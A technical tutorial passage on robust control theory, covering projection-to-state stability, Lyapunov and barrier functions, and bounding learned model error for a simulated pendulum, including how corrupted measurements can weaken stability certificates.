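The model error has size |x||d|, so at d = 50 it is fifty times as large as the restoring force. But with V = x₁² + x₂², the two terms containing d cancel, so dV/dt = −2V for every d. An adversary who controls the rotation can make the state spiral arbitrarily fast without slowing its return to zero. The cancellation depends on the choice of V, because with V = x₁² + 100x₂², dV/dt contains the term −198x₁x₂d.

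### The projection, the projected disturbance and the PSS bound

Taylor and colleagues define a dynamic projection as a continuously differentiable function Π that maps the state to k numbers and satisfies

σ₁(|x|) ≤ |Π(x)| ≤ σ₂(|x|)

for some K∞ functions σ₁ and σ₂. The lower bound excludes most of what the word "projection" suggests. Dropping x₂ from the pair (x₁, x₂), for instance, maps the distant state (0, 5) to zero. A dynamic projection may discard the direction of the state but must keep track of its distance from the equilibrium. A CLF does exactly this with k = 1, because its definition already includes such a two-sided bound.

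Write the disturbed system as dx/dt = f(x, u, d), and let DΠ(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of Π. By the chain rule, Π(x) changes at the rate DΠ(x)f(x, u, d). Separating the undisturbed part gives

dΠ(x)/dt = DΠ(x)f(x, u, 0) + δ, with δ = DΠ(x)[f(x, u, d) − f(x, u, 0)].

The remainder δ is the projected disturbance. If Π is V, then δ is a single number, the part of dV/dt due to the disturbance.

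Given a controller, the system is projection-to-state stable with respect to Π if there are a class KL function β and a K∞ function γ such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|δ|) for all t ≥ 0.

This is the ISS inequality with δ in place of d. If Π(x) = x and the disturbance is added to the equations of motion, then δ = d and the two notions are the same. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version for safety and defines δ more loosely, as the difference between the projection's actual rate of change and the rate given by a model.

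### Theorem 1: from the projection back to the state

The theorem assumes a function W of the projection, with

α₁(|Π(x)|) ≤ W(Π(x)) ≤ α₂(|Π(x)|),

and requires that whenever |Π(x)| ≥ χ(|δ|), some input u gives dW/dt ≤ −α(|Π(x)|). All four comparison functions are in K∞. The conclusion is that the system is PSS with respect to Π under a suitable controller. That controller does not need to know δ, because δ contributes a separate term to dW/dt. As long as δ does not itself depend on the input, the u that makes dW/dt smallest is the same for every δ.

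**Treat δ as the input.** Suppose W ≥ α₂(χ(|δ|)). Since W is at most α₂(|Π(x)|), it follows that |Π(x)| ≥ χ(|δ|), so the controller achieves

dW/dt ≤ −α(|Π(x)|) ≤ −α(α₂⁻¹(W)).

Only W and δ appear in this condition. (The published proof has this implication the wrong way round, although the theorem is correct. The speaker notes for the talk include a reminder to "get the implication right".)

**Obtain the ISS bound for the projection.** The comparison argument for ISS now applies with W in place of V and δ in place of d. W decays until it reaches c = α₂(χ(sup|δ|)), and it can't rise above c again. Sontag and Wang (1999), in *Lyapunov Characterizations of Input to Output Stability*, prove a step like this by contradiction. If W later reached c + ε, then just before it first did so it would already have been above c, where it can only fall. Converting W back to |Π(x)| with α₁ gives

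|Π(x(t))| ≤ β(|Π(x(0))|, t) + γ(sup|δ|).

The equation for Π(x) still contains the full state x, so knowing Π and δ is not enough to solve it. The comparison argument avoids this problem because it needs only an inequality for W.

**Return to the state.** The projection's lower bound gives |x| ≤ σ₁⁻¹(|Π(x)|), and its upper bound gives |Π(x(0))| ≤ σ₂(|x(0)|). Therefore

|x(t)| ≤ σ₁⁻¹( β(σ₂(|x(0)|), t) + γ(sup|δ|) ).

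**Separate the terms.** The transient and the disturbance are now inside one function. For positive a and b, the sum a + b is at most twice the larger of the two, so any increasing function σ satisfies

σ(a + b) ≤ σ(2a) + σ(2b).

This is the weak triangle inequality. Applying it to σ₁⁻¹ gives the PSS bound with

β′(r, t) = σ₁⁻¹(2β(σ₂(r), t)) and γ′(r) = σ₁⁻¹(2γ(r)).

The factors of 2 come from writing the bound as a sum. The comparison argument bounds |Π(x)| by the larger of a transient and a gain term, and applying σ₁⁻¹ to the larger of two numbers gives the larger of the two results. Keeping the maximum throughout would therefore avoid the factors of 2.

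### Corollary 1: V as the projection

Theorem 1 still requires finding W. Corollary 1 removes this requirement for any system whose undisturbed part dx/dt = f(x, u, 0) has a CLF V, by using V as the projection.

Since V is a CLF, there is a controller k that gives dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) without a disturbance. With one,

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + δ.

Now split the decay rate, as the share λ did for ISS, into two K∞ functions, α = α_p + α_q, and set α_q against the disturbance. Whenever α_q(|x|) ≥ |δ|,

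dV/dt ≤ −α_p(|x|).

Let α₁ and α₂ now be the functions that bound V from below and above. If V ≥ α₂(α_q⁻¹(|δ|)), then |x| ≥ α_q⁻¹(|δ|), and so

dV/dt ≤ −α_p(α₂⁻¹(V)).

This is the condition in Theorem 1 with Π = V and W(V) = V, so the system is PSS with respect to V. The controller was chosen for the undisturbed system alone.

In maximum form, the gain is α₁⁻¹(α₂(α_q⁻¹(r))). This is the ISS formula with α_q⁻¹ in place of χ, and the gain can be loose for the same reasons.

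The proof requires only an upper bound on δ, because a negative δ makes V fall faster. We can therefore replace |δ| with the larger of δ and zero.

The corollary places almost no restriction on how the disturbance enters. It covers dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d, in which a constant disturbance d = 1 drives the state to infinity in finite time. The inequality still holds because δ also becomes infinite. PSS therefore distinguishes robust systems from fragile ones only with a separate bound on δ.

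### A system that is PSS but not ISS

For dx/dt = −x + xd and V = x²/2,

dV/dt = x(−x + xd) = −2V + δ, with δ = x²d.

This is a linear equation in V, so one can solve it directly instead of splitting the decay rate:

V(t) = e^(−2t)V(0) + ∫e^(−2(t−s))δ(s)ds ≤ e^(−2t)V(0) + sup|δ|/2,

where the integral runs from 0 to t. Since x² = 2V, it follows that x(t)² ≤ e^(−2t)x(0)² + sup|δ|. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so

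|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + √(sup|δ|).

The system is PSS, although no bound in terms of sup|d| exists. The gain √r is the best possible, because if the adversary could adjust d to hold δ at a constant positive value, x² would settle at that value. Following the two general proofs literally, with the decay rate split in half, gives the weaker bound √2·e^(−t/2)|x(0)| + 2√(sup|δ|).

At d = 2 the state grows like e^t, and δ = 2x² grows with it, so the supremum of δ over all time is infinite. Because later disturbances cannot affect the present, we can instead take the supremum only up to time t. From x(0) = 1, the state at t = 3 is 20.1 and δ has reached about 807, which gives a bound of 28.5. This bound is correct but useless as a prediction, since computing δ requires knowing the state.

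The same problem affects measurements of smaller attacks. In a run from x(0) = 1 with d = 0.9, the largest δ is 0.9. The same attack from x(0) = 10 produces a δ of 90. An engineer who recorded δ in the first run and treated 0.9 as the adversary's limit would underestimate δ in the second run by a factor of 100.

### From a bounded adversary to a bounded δ

We usually know something about the adversary's limit D on |d|, such as the greatest force an actuator can exert. To turn this into a limit on δ, choose a sublevel set of V and find two constants that are valid on it. Let the disturbance change the dynamics by at most L|d|, and let the gradient of V have size at most G. With V as the projection, δ is the inner product of the gradient with the change in the dynamics, so

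|δ| ≤ GLD

as long as the state is in the set.

The set must therefore be forward invariant, which holds if α(|x|) > GLD everywhere on its boundary. Then |δ| ≤ GLD at all times, and Corollary 1 applies on the set. In their result for learned models, Taylor and colleagues make the same kind of check on the boundary of a sublevel set. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can choose an initial state outside the set.

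The table shows this applied to three equations, all with V = x²/2 and the set of states between −R and R. In each case G = R, and without a disturbance V decays at rate R² at the edge of the set.

| Equation | δ | L on the set | Limit GLD on the size of δ | The set is invariant if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + d | xd | 1 | RD | D < R |
| dx/dt = −x + xd | x²d | R | R²D | D < 1 |
| dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d | x(x² + 1)d | R² + 1 | R(R² + 1)D | D < R/(R² + 1) |

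All three have the PSS bound |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + √(sup|δ|), because they share the same undisturbed part.

For dx/dt = −x + d, take D = 0.2 and R = 5. The set is invariant, |δ| is at most 1, and so

|x(t)| ≤ 5e^(−t) + 1.

The direct calculation gave a lasting deviation of at most 0.2, so using δ makes the bound five times too large. The limit on δ allows for states near 5, where a push of 0.2 changes V quickly, but the state soon leaves that region. We can therefore wait until the state is only slightly above 1, choose a smaller set that contains it, and repeat the calculation. Each round replaces R with a value just above √(RD). The successive bounds on the deviation are about 1, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.24, and they approach 0.2.

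For dx/dt = −x + xd, every such set is invariant if the adversary's limit D is below 1. Repeating the argument then shrinks R towards zero, which proves convergence. At D = 1, no set passes the test, and convergence also fails.

For the equation dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d with D = 0.2, the condition holds for R between 0.209 and 4.79. A state that starts within 4.79 of zero stays there and eventually comes arbitrarily close to the range within 0.209. Neither bound can be improved, because both are resting points under a constant disturbance of 0.2, and a state beyond 4.79 diverges under that disturbance. No R satisfies the condition when D is 0.5 or more. A set of any size is invariant for a small enough D, but the limit on D falls from 0.5 at R = 1 to about 0.1 at R = 10 and 0.01 at R = 100. The counterexample of Angeli and colleagues is a reason not to mistake such a collection of local results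 for global ISS.

The product GLD can also be far too pessimistic in more than one dimension, because it is calculated as if the disturbance pointed directly along the gradient of V. In the rotating system, the disturbance always acts at right angles to the gradient, so δ is zero and no amount of rotation can destabilise the system. Yet with V = x₁² + x₂² on a disc of radius R, G is 2R and L is R, so GLD is 2R²D. The decay at the edge is 2R², so the test fails at D = 1.

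### Choosing V to limit δ

The invariant set is sometimes unnecessary if V has a bounded gradient. For dx/dt = −x + d, take V = √(1 + x²) − 1. Its slope is always less than 1 in magnitude, so |δ| is at most D at every state, and Corollary 1 gives a global bound in terms of D. The resulting bound on the lasting deviation is about 0.47 for D = 0.2, more than twice the true value, and about 10.05 for D = 10, which is nearly exact. More generally, if G and L are valid everywhere, PSS with respect to V implies ISS.

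The same approach fails for dx/dt = −x + xd, as it must, since that system is not ISS. With V = ln(1 + x²),

dV/dt = −2x²/(1 + x²) + δ, with δ = 2x²d/(1 + x²).

With the new V, |δ| is at most 2D everywhere, but the decay rate now levels off at 2, and Corollary 1 needs one that grows without limit. Once D reaches 1, the permitted disturbance can offset all of the decay.

### When δ depends on the control input

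Let the true system be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, while the engineer's model has f̂ and ĝ. If V is the projection, the model error contributes

δ = a(x)ᵀu + b(x), with a(x) = (g(x) − ĝ(x))ᵀ∇V(x) and b(x) = (f(x) − f̂(x))ᵀ∇V(x).

The controller therefore helps determine the disturbance it has to overcome. Taylor and colleagues require the controller to keep disturbances of this type bounded over time. They also estimate a and b from data, which reduces δ to the error left after the fit.

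Suppose a motor delivers only 70 per cent of the push that the model predicts, so that the model is dx/dt = x + u but the true system is dx/dt = x + 0.7u. With V = x²/2, δ = −0.3xu. The controller u = −2x gives

predicted dV/dt = −x², δ = 0.6x², actual dV/dt = −0.4x²,

and the loop still converges. With the gentler controller u = −1.2x, δ is only 0.36x², but the predicted decay is 0.2x², and the state diverges. With u = −10x, δ increases to 3x² while the predicted decay increases to 9x². Reducing δ by using a weaker controller would have made this system less safe. What matters is whether the decay exceeds δ.

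A fixed limit on δ also needs a limit on u. *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (2022), which uses the safety version of the theory, assumes that |δ(x, u)| stays below one constant for all permitted states and inputs. In the motor example, with |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 8, that constant is 4.8. Under the controller u = −2x, |δ| is at most 2.4 over the same states, but the larger constant remains valid when learning changes the controller, as long as the state and input stay within their limits.

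Attacks on the actuator combine with this kind of model error. If an adversary adds w to the command, the model predicts a contribution of xw to dV/dt. If the motor is 30 per cent stronger than the model assumes, the actual contribution is 1.3xw, so an attack limited to 0.2 has the effect of one limited to 0.26. An engineer who bounds the model error assuming no attack, and the attack assuming a perfect model, will miss the extra 0.3xw that appears when both are present.

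### Comparison with input-to-output stability

The older theory of systems with outputs has a property with a similar name. Sontag and Wang, in *Notions of Input to Output Stability*, call a system with output y = h(x) input-to-output stable (IOS) if solutions exist for all time and

|y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|).

Input-to-output stability (IOS) bounds a function of the state in terms of the original disturbance, whereas projection-to-state stability (PSS) bounds the full state in terms of a projection of the disturbance. An engineer who cares only about a robot's tracking error might be content with IOS, even though it doesn't guarantee a bound on the rest of the state.

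Because an IOS output may ignore part of the state, its transient can depend on variables that the output does not show. Sontag and Wang (1999) give the example

dx₁/dt = 0, dx₂/dt = −(2x₂ + d)/(1 + x₁²), y = x₂.

Without a disturbance, the output decays like e^(−2t) if x₁ = 0 but 101 times more slowly if x₁ = 10. An adversary who picks the initial x₁ can therefore make recovery arbitrarily slow without changing the initial output. The lower bound on a dynamic projection prevents this, since the projection cannot be small while x₁ is large. The transient in the proof of Theorem 1 therefore depends only on |Π(x(0))|. In Sontag and Wang's terms, the proof shows that Π(x) is a state-independent IOS output with δ as the input, and then uses the lower bound to limit the size of x.

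PSS more closely resembles a form of detectability, which concerns how much one can infer about the state from measurements. Krichman, Sontag and Wang, in *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, study the inequality

|x(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0)|, t), γ₁(sup|u|), γ₂(sup|y|) },

which they call IOSS. They prove that it is equivalent to the existence of a smooth function V, with the usual two-sided bound, such that

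dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ₁(|u|) + σ₂(|y|).

Dropping the input term and treating δ as the measured output gives this the form of the inequality in Corollary 1. The match is inexact because their output depends only on the state, while δ may also depend on the disturbance and the control input.

Sontag and Wang caution that IOSS is not a notion of stability. The system dx/dt = x with output y = x satisfies IOSS because a small output implies a small state, but the state grows without limit. Setting d = 2 in dx/dt = −x + xd produces the same system, with δ = 2x² in place of the output.

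Sontag describes how the two older properties fit together: a system is ISS if and only if it is both IOS and IOSS. Small inputs lead to small outputs, and small inputs and outputs lead to a small state. There is a similar route from PSS to ISS. Suppose that, in addition to the PSS bound, there are comparison functions β₂ and γ₂ such that

|δ(t)| ≤ β₂(|x(0)|, t) + γ₂(sup|d|)

for every initial state and every disturbance. The two bounds together limit the state at time t/2. Applying the PSS bound again from t/2 onwards uses only the later values of δ, from which most of the initial transient has disappeared. As t increases, the contribution of the initial state vanishes, leaving a bound in terms of sup|d|, which is ISS.

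This extra condition on δ can be as hard to prove as ISS, because δ usually contains the state. For the system dx/dt = −x + d, for example, δ = xd, so proving that δ settles to a small value requires proving that x does. The constant GLD is a cruder substitute with no decaying term, but repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller sets recovers the decay.

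## An inverted pendulum: bounding the projected disturbance from data

The PSS bound requires a limit on the projected disturbance δ. In the second half of their 2019 paper, Taylor and colleagues derive one from measurements and test it on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base must keep upright. Their limit covers model error if the measurements are accurate and a few assumed constants are large enough. An adversary who can alter the data could cause either condition to fail.

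### How the pendulum's model error enters dV/dt

Let θ be the pendulum's angle from upright and ω its angular velocity. For a weightless rod of length ℓ with a mass m at the end, and a motor torque u,

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²).

The dynamics are affine in the control, which means that u appears only multiplied by a coefficient. The engineer's model has the same form but uses estimates m̂ and ℓ̂. Let p be the slope of V in the direction of ω. Since dV/dt contains the term p·dω/dt, the model error changes it by

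δ = au + b, with a = p(1/(mℓ²) − 1/(m̂ℓ̂²)) and b = pg(1/ℓ − 1/ℓ̂) sin θ.

This is the general formula δ = a(x)ᵀu + b(x) for a single motor. Small errors in the parameters can make a large difference to the effect of the torque. If the true mass and length are both 30 per cent above their estimates, mℓ² is 1.3³ times its estimate, and the torque has 46 per cent of the predicted effect. If both are 30 per cent below, the torque has 2.9 times the predicted effect.

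After Taylor and colleagues add their fitted correction, âᵀu + b̂, to the predicted dV/dt, a and b stand for the remaining errors.

### Building the uncertainty set

Nobody knows a(x) and b(x) exactly, but past measurements rule out some values. An uncertainty set Δ(x) is a bounded set of pairs (a, b) that is certain to contain the true pair at x. So at x, dV/dt is at most its predicted value plus the largest value of aᵀu + b over Δ(x).

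Each data record consists of a state x′, an input u′ and a measured value of dV/dt. Let r be the absolute difference between this measurement and the prediction. Then |a(x′)ᵀu′ + b(x′)| = r.

Carrying this over to another state x requires a limit on how quickly the model error varies. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit: a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let A(x) be the error in the model's input coefficients and B(x) the error in the rest of its equations of motion. Suppose they have Lipschitz constants L_A and L_B, and sizes of at most M_A and M_B in the region of interest. Taylor and colleagues prove that |a(x)ᵀu′ + b(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the sum of four terms:

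- r, the error observed at the record.
- |x − x′|·s·(L_A|u′| + L_B), where s is the smaller of |∇V(x)| and |∇V(x′)|. This allows for the model being wrong by a different amount at x.
- |∇V(x) − ∇V(x′)|·(M_A|u′| + M_B). Even if the model error is the same at both states, it affects V differently where V has a different gradient.
- |(â(x) − â(x′))ᵀu′ + b̂(x) − b̂(x′)|, the amount by which the learned correction changes between the two states.

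The uncertainty set at x consists of all pairs (a, b) that satisfy the inequality for every record.

The earlier motor delivers 70 per cent of the predicted push, and the model is dx/dt = x + u with V = x²/2. A record at x′ = 1 and u′ = 1 gives r = 0.3. If the engineer assumes L_A = L_B = 0.2 and M_A = M_B = 0.5, and has not yet fitted a correction, then at x = 1.1 and for the same input, ε is 0.3 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.44, while the true error is 0.33. At x = 3, ε is 3.1 and the true error is 0.9. The assumed sizes M_A and M_B alone would give a bound of 3 there, so the record does not improve the bound at that distance.

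Learning reduces only the first term. With the perfect correction â(x) = −0.3x, r is zero and the true remaining error is zero at every state. The bound at x = 1.1 is still 0.17, because the second and third terms are unchanged and the fourth adds 0.03. Reducing the bound further requires records closer to x or smaller constants.

### Why the worst case is a linear program

For a given state x and control k, the quantity aᵀk + b is linear in the unknowns a and b. Each record contributes two linear inequalities, aᵀu′ + b ≤ ε and −(aᵀu′ + b) ≤ ε, so the uncertainty set is a polyhedron. Maximising a linear function over a polyhedron is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the set is bounded, the maximum is at one of its corners.

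With one motor, one can solve the program by hand. Suppose there are records at u = 1 and u = −1, both with ε = 0.1. Then

|a + b| ≤ 0.1 and |−a + b| ≤ 0.1,

which together say that |a| + |b| ≤ 0.1. The set is a diamond with corners at (±0.1, 0) and (0, ±0.1), and checking the corners gives

largest ak + b = 0.1·max(|k|, 1).

The worst-case error at a control of 5 is therefore 0.5. Both records show an error of only 0.1, but part of that error may grow in proportion to the control.

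If the only record is at u = 1, the set is the infinite strip |a + b| ≤ 0.1, which contains points such as a = 1,000 with b = −1,000. The worst case is 0.1 for k = 1 and infinite for any other control. The engineer could still fall back on the assumed sizes M_A and M_B, but the data would add nothing for other controls.

Two records with nearly equal inputs are only slightly better than one. If ε = 0.1 at both u = 1 and u = 0.9, the pair a = −2, b = 1.9 fits both records and gives a worst-case δ of 3.9 at k = −1, which is 39 times the error in the data. Records at u = 0.75 and u = 1.25 reduce the worst-case δ to 0.8.

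Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, give a general condition for a similar set to be bounded. For a system with m motors, the set is bounded if the data contain m + 1 input vectors that are linearly independent once a 1 is appended to each. A robot with six motors thus needs at least seven records. *Convex computation of cost bounds for data-driven nonlinear optimal control* (2026) treats only the effect of the input as unknown, so its set is bounded if the inputs span the input space. Even a bounded set can be enormous at states far from the records.

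### From the worst case to an invariant region

Suppose the controller k makes the predicted dV/dt at most −α(|x|), and split α into α_p + α_q as in the proof of Corollary 1. Theorem 2 gives a condition on the boundary of a sublevel set Ω of V. If the largest value of aᵀk(x) + b over the uncertainty set is at most α_q(|x|) at every state on that boundary, then V falls there at a rate of at least α_p(|x|). This makes Ω forward invariant and the system PSS on it, even if V rises at some states inside Ω.

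Corollary 2 describes where the state ends up. Let μ be an upper bound on the worst case throughout a region. Then V decreases wherever |x| ≥ α_q⁻¹(μ). If some sublevel set Ω lies within the region and contains the ball of radius α_q⁻¹(μ), every trajectory that starts in Ω approaches the residual set, which is the smallest sublevel set containing that ball. Once the state is in the residual set, the corollary guarantees only that it stays there.

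Take the model dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x and V = x²/2, so the predicted dV/dt is −x². Suppose there are enough records at u = ±1 to give ε = 0.1 at every state with |x| ≤ 1. At |x| = 1 the control has size 2 and the worst-case δ is 0.2. This is less than half of the predicted decay, which is 0.5, so the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant. With μ = 0.2 and half of the decay, the residual set is |x| ≤ 0.63. Using nearly all of the decay to offset δ shrinks it to about |x| ≤ 0.45. Inside that set the control is smaller than 1, so the worst-case δ is only 0.1, and applying the corollary again reduces the limit to 0.32.

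By Corollary 3, if a new uncertainty set lies inside the old one at every state, the same μ holds on a region at least as large, and the same region has a μ at least as small. More data can therefore strengthen a controller's guarantee without changing how the robot moves.

### DaCLyF, the learning algorithm

The records come from an algorithm that Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, introduced under the name DaCLyF (Dataset Aggregation for Control Lyapunov Functions). It starts with a CLF designed for the estimated model, a baseline controller and an empty dataset, and repeats six steps:

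1. Run the system from a sampled starting state under the current controller, adding random perturbations to the commands.
2. Compute V along the recorded run and differentiate it numerically to estimate dV/dt.
3. Add the new records to all the earlier ones.
4. Fit â and b̂ so that the predicted dV/dt plus âᵀu + b̂ matches the measured values.
5. Find the correction to the baseline command that has the lowest quadratic cost and makes the newly predicted dV/dt at most −α(|x|).
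6. Multiply this correction by a trust coefficient between 0 and 1 and add it to the baseline command. The coefficient rises from one episode to the next.

The repetition matters because a controller determines which states it visits. A network trained once on the baseline controller's data would have to extrapolate as soon as the improved controller reached new states. Raising the trust coefficient gradually keeps the data close to the states the current controller visits.

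The random perturbations are necessary because many pairs of functions fit the same data. If every record at some state has u = 1, then a = 0.1 with b = 0 fits as well as a = 0 with b = 0.1, but the two pairs predict different errors at u = −1. The same ambiguity makes the uncertainty set an infinite strip.

Two details of the algorithm weaken the connection to Theorem 2, which assumes that the controller always achieves the predicted decay. With a trust coefficient w below 1, the controller applies only part of the correction. The predicted dV/dt is then w times its value under the corrected command plus 1 − w times its value under the baseline, which may not achieve the decay. The original version also lets the controller violate the decay condition, subject to a penalty, because near the desired trajectory the gradient of V approaches zero and small fitting errors become relatively large.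 Taylor and colleagues report that in practice this relaxation leads to ISS behaviour around the trajectory.

The first test of DaCLyF used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with model parameters off by up to 10 per cent. After 20 episodes, DaCLyF followed the desired tilt better than either the baseline or a controller that relied on the uncorrected model. Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar results.

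### The pendulum simulation

The pendulum's true mass and length differ from their estimates by up to 30 per cent. The baseline is a proportional-derivative controller, whose torque is a weighted sum of the errors in angle and angular velocity. Two-layer neural networks with 200 hidden units represent â and b̂ and take the state and the gradient of V as inputs. The exploration noise is uniform and scaled to 25 per cent of the size of the current command.

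Taylor and colleagues report the results in two figures. The first plots the angle over time and shows that the final controller follows the desired trajectory more closely than the baseline does. The second compares the final controller with one that relies on the original model, drawing an observed trajectory for each over a map of the upper bound on δ at different angles and angular velocities. The final controller stays near the training data, where the bound is comparatively small, while the model-based controller leaves that region and enters states where the bound is large.

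The tracking result is clear, but the certificate is much weaker. In their speaker notes, Taylor and colleagues say the maps show only a "mild improvement" in the worst-case bounds, and their closing slide describes a gap between the data needed for good performance and the data needed to certify stability. The poster *A Control Lyapunov Function Approach to Episodic Learning*, by Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, prints the maps with a logarithmic colour scale from about −1 to 4, which spans a factor of about 150 if the logarithm is natural and 100,000 if it is base 10. The poster states that certifying PSS along the trajectory would require targeted exploration of the inputs.

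The maps also come from randomly sampled states near the training data, and each coloured cell shows the largest bound among its samples. Corollary 2 requires the largest bound over a whole region, including the states between the samples. Taylor and colleagues report no sublevel set that passes the test of Theorem 2.

The simulation had no adversary. The errors in mass and length were constant, and the perturbations were random. A hostile torque, a false angle reading or a deliberately bad starting state could each have led the pendulum away from the data, to states where the bound is large.

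### A controller that plans for the whole set

In the 2019 method, the engineer designs a controller and then checks it against the uncertainty set. The 2020 paper builds the set into the controller. At each moment, the controller chooses the command closest to a preferred one, subject to V falling fast enough for every model error consistent with the data.

Taylor and colleagues also keep the sign of each observed error, which the 2019 method discards. Suppose a motor is 30 per cent stronger than the model predicts. With V = x²/2 at x = 1, the true values are a = 0.3 and b = 0, so under u = −2 the error is δ = au + b = −0.6, and V falls faster than predicted. With exact measurements, the errors at u = 1 and u = −1 are 0.3 and −0.3. These signed errors determine a and b exactly, but their absolute values are also consistent with a = −0.3 and b = 0, which would make δ a harmful +0.6 under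 u = −2.

A suitable command does not always exist. If the uncertainty set is bounded, the controller has a torque that is certain to work at a given state exactly when the set excludes the case where the motors have no effect on V and V does not fall fast enough by itself.

The 2020 simulation again used a pendulum. Its motor is weakest when the rod is upright, where the torque has only about 18 per cent of the effect that the model predicts. A controller designed as if the model were exact failed to stabilise the pendulum, while the robust controller succeeded. The robust controller did about as well with data from two well-chosen torques as with data from six, but both datasets covered the relevant states densely, with a grid spacing of 0.025. The simulation had no measurement noise and no attacker.

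### Corrupted derivative measurements

If someone can falsify each measured dV/dt by up to η, an observed error r could come from a true error as large as r + η. Every constraint must therefore use ε + η instead of ε. Taylor and colleagues mention making the corresponding change to the 2020 method by adding a constant offset for bounded noise.

The table shows the effect on the scalar example with u = −2x, records at u = ±1, and ε = 0.1. The last column gives the smallest residual set that repeated use of Corollary 2 can approach.

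| η | Worst-case δ at the edge, where the predicted decay is 1 | Limit on the final size of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | no guarantee |

Small sensor errors can produce such values of η. Numerical differentiation subtracts two values of V and divides by the time between them. Near x = 1, an error of 0.001 in a reading changes V by about 0.001. If an attacker shifts one reading up by this amount and the next one, 0.01 time units later, down by the same amount, the computed dV/dt is wrong by 0.2. This nearly doubles the bound on the final state. A constant offset does far less harm because it mostly cancels in the subtraction. Taking readings further apart reduces the amplification but averages dV/dt over a longer stretch of the run.

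The effect is worse when the inputs in the data are similar. With records only at u = 1 and u = 0.9, each unit of η adds 39 units to the worst case at k = −1. Diverse inputs therefore protect against falsified measurements as well as uncertainty about the model.

An engineer who doesn't widen the constraints can end up with a false certificate. Suppose a = −0.1 and b = 0 at some state, and a thousand genuine records at u = ±1 all show an error of 0.1. At k = −2 the computed worst case is 0.2, which equals the true δ. If an attacker adds one record at the same state and u = 1 that shows no error, the computed worst case falls to 0.15, below the true value. The genuine records can't correct this, because the uncertainty set keeps only the pairs that satisfy every constraint. But adding a record with an exaggerated error doesn't change the set.

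The engineer cannot detect such tampering from the 2019 set, because it always contains the pair (0, 0) and so contradictory records never make it empty. With signed errors, contradictory records can make the set empty. The engineer still has to check for this, because any command satisfies a requirement to cope with every member of an empty set.

False state readings do further damage because they assign a measured error to the wrong state and change the prediction used to calculate that error.

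### What the data cannot supply

The construction assumes that the model error depends only on the state and the input, not on time. The uncertainty set therefore doesn't cover an attack that leaves the data alone and begins once the controller is running. In the scalar example, an attack of up to 0.2 on the motor command adds as much as 0.22 to dV/dt at the edge of the set |x| ≤ 1. With the 0.2 from model error, the total is at most 0.42, well below the predicted decay of 1, so the set remains invariant. But the engineer has to add the 0.22 separately, and the attack's limit of 0.2 has to come from knowledge of the motor or the attacker.

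The constants L_A, L_B, M_A and M_B are also assumptions. If any of them is too small, the set may exclude the true error even when every measurement is exact. In the 2020 simulation, Taylor and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constants from the pendulum's true equations, but an engineer with an unknown robot does not have the robot's true equations.

The assumption is still common. *Convex computation of cost bounds for data-driven nonlinear optimal control* (November 2026) requires a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar assumption and justifies it by citing the many methods for estimating the constant from data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one such method, which repeatedly draws a set of record pairs, takes the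 steepest slope in each set, and fits a distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest possible slope.

Such an estimate cannot replace a known bound. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) notes that its estimate converges only in the limit and that with finite data it typically comes with a confidence level. Even uncorrupted data can give a misleading estimate. In the earlier example, the bumps under the car, and therefore the model error, repeat about every 0.35 units of distance. Measurements spaced exactly one bump apart would all show the same error, giving an estimated Lipschitz constant of zero.

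An attacker can deliberately produce the same illusion. If two records are 0.1 apart and he can falsify each by 0.05, he can hide a slope of 1 between them. Widening the constraints by η = 0.05 corrects the observed errors but not a Lipschitz constant estimated from the same records, so the engineer has to enlarge that constant too.

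## A Segway and a walking robot: bounding how far a system leaves its safe set

Stability requires a system to converge to one state, such as a pendulum standing upright, but many tasks require less. A Segway must not tip over, and a walking robot's foot must land on the next stone. For such tasks, engineers define a safe set of states and ask how far a disturbance can push the system outside it. As with stability, if the projected disturbance δ can be bounded, that bound also limits this distance.

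### Control barrier functions

Let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state, some input achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an extended class K∞ function, meaning a K∞ function extended to negative inputs, where it takes negative values. The usual choice is α(h) = kh with k > 0.

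At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition stops h from falling and makes the set forward invariant. Inside the set, h can fall no faster than kh, so the system has to slow down as it approaches the edge. Outside, the condition forces h to rise, which brings the state back towards the set.

Engineers mostly use a CBF in a safety filter, which corrects another controller's commands. If the dynamics are affine in the control, the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program, which a computer can do a thousand times a second.

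### Input-to-state safety

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which small sensing errors made vehicles cross their lane limits and delays made flying robots collide. The standard remedy was to add a safety margin, but there was no theory for determining how large it had to be.

The first example is the system dx/dt = −x + x²u with the requirement x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. The controller u = 0 is safe. If an adversary adds d = 1 to the command, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + x², and a state that starts at 2 reaches infinity after 0.69 time units.

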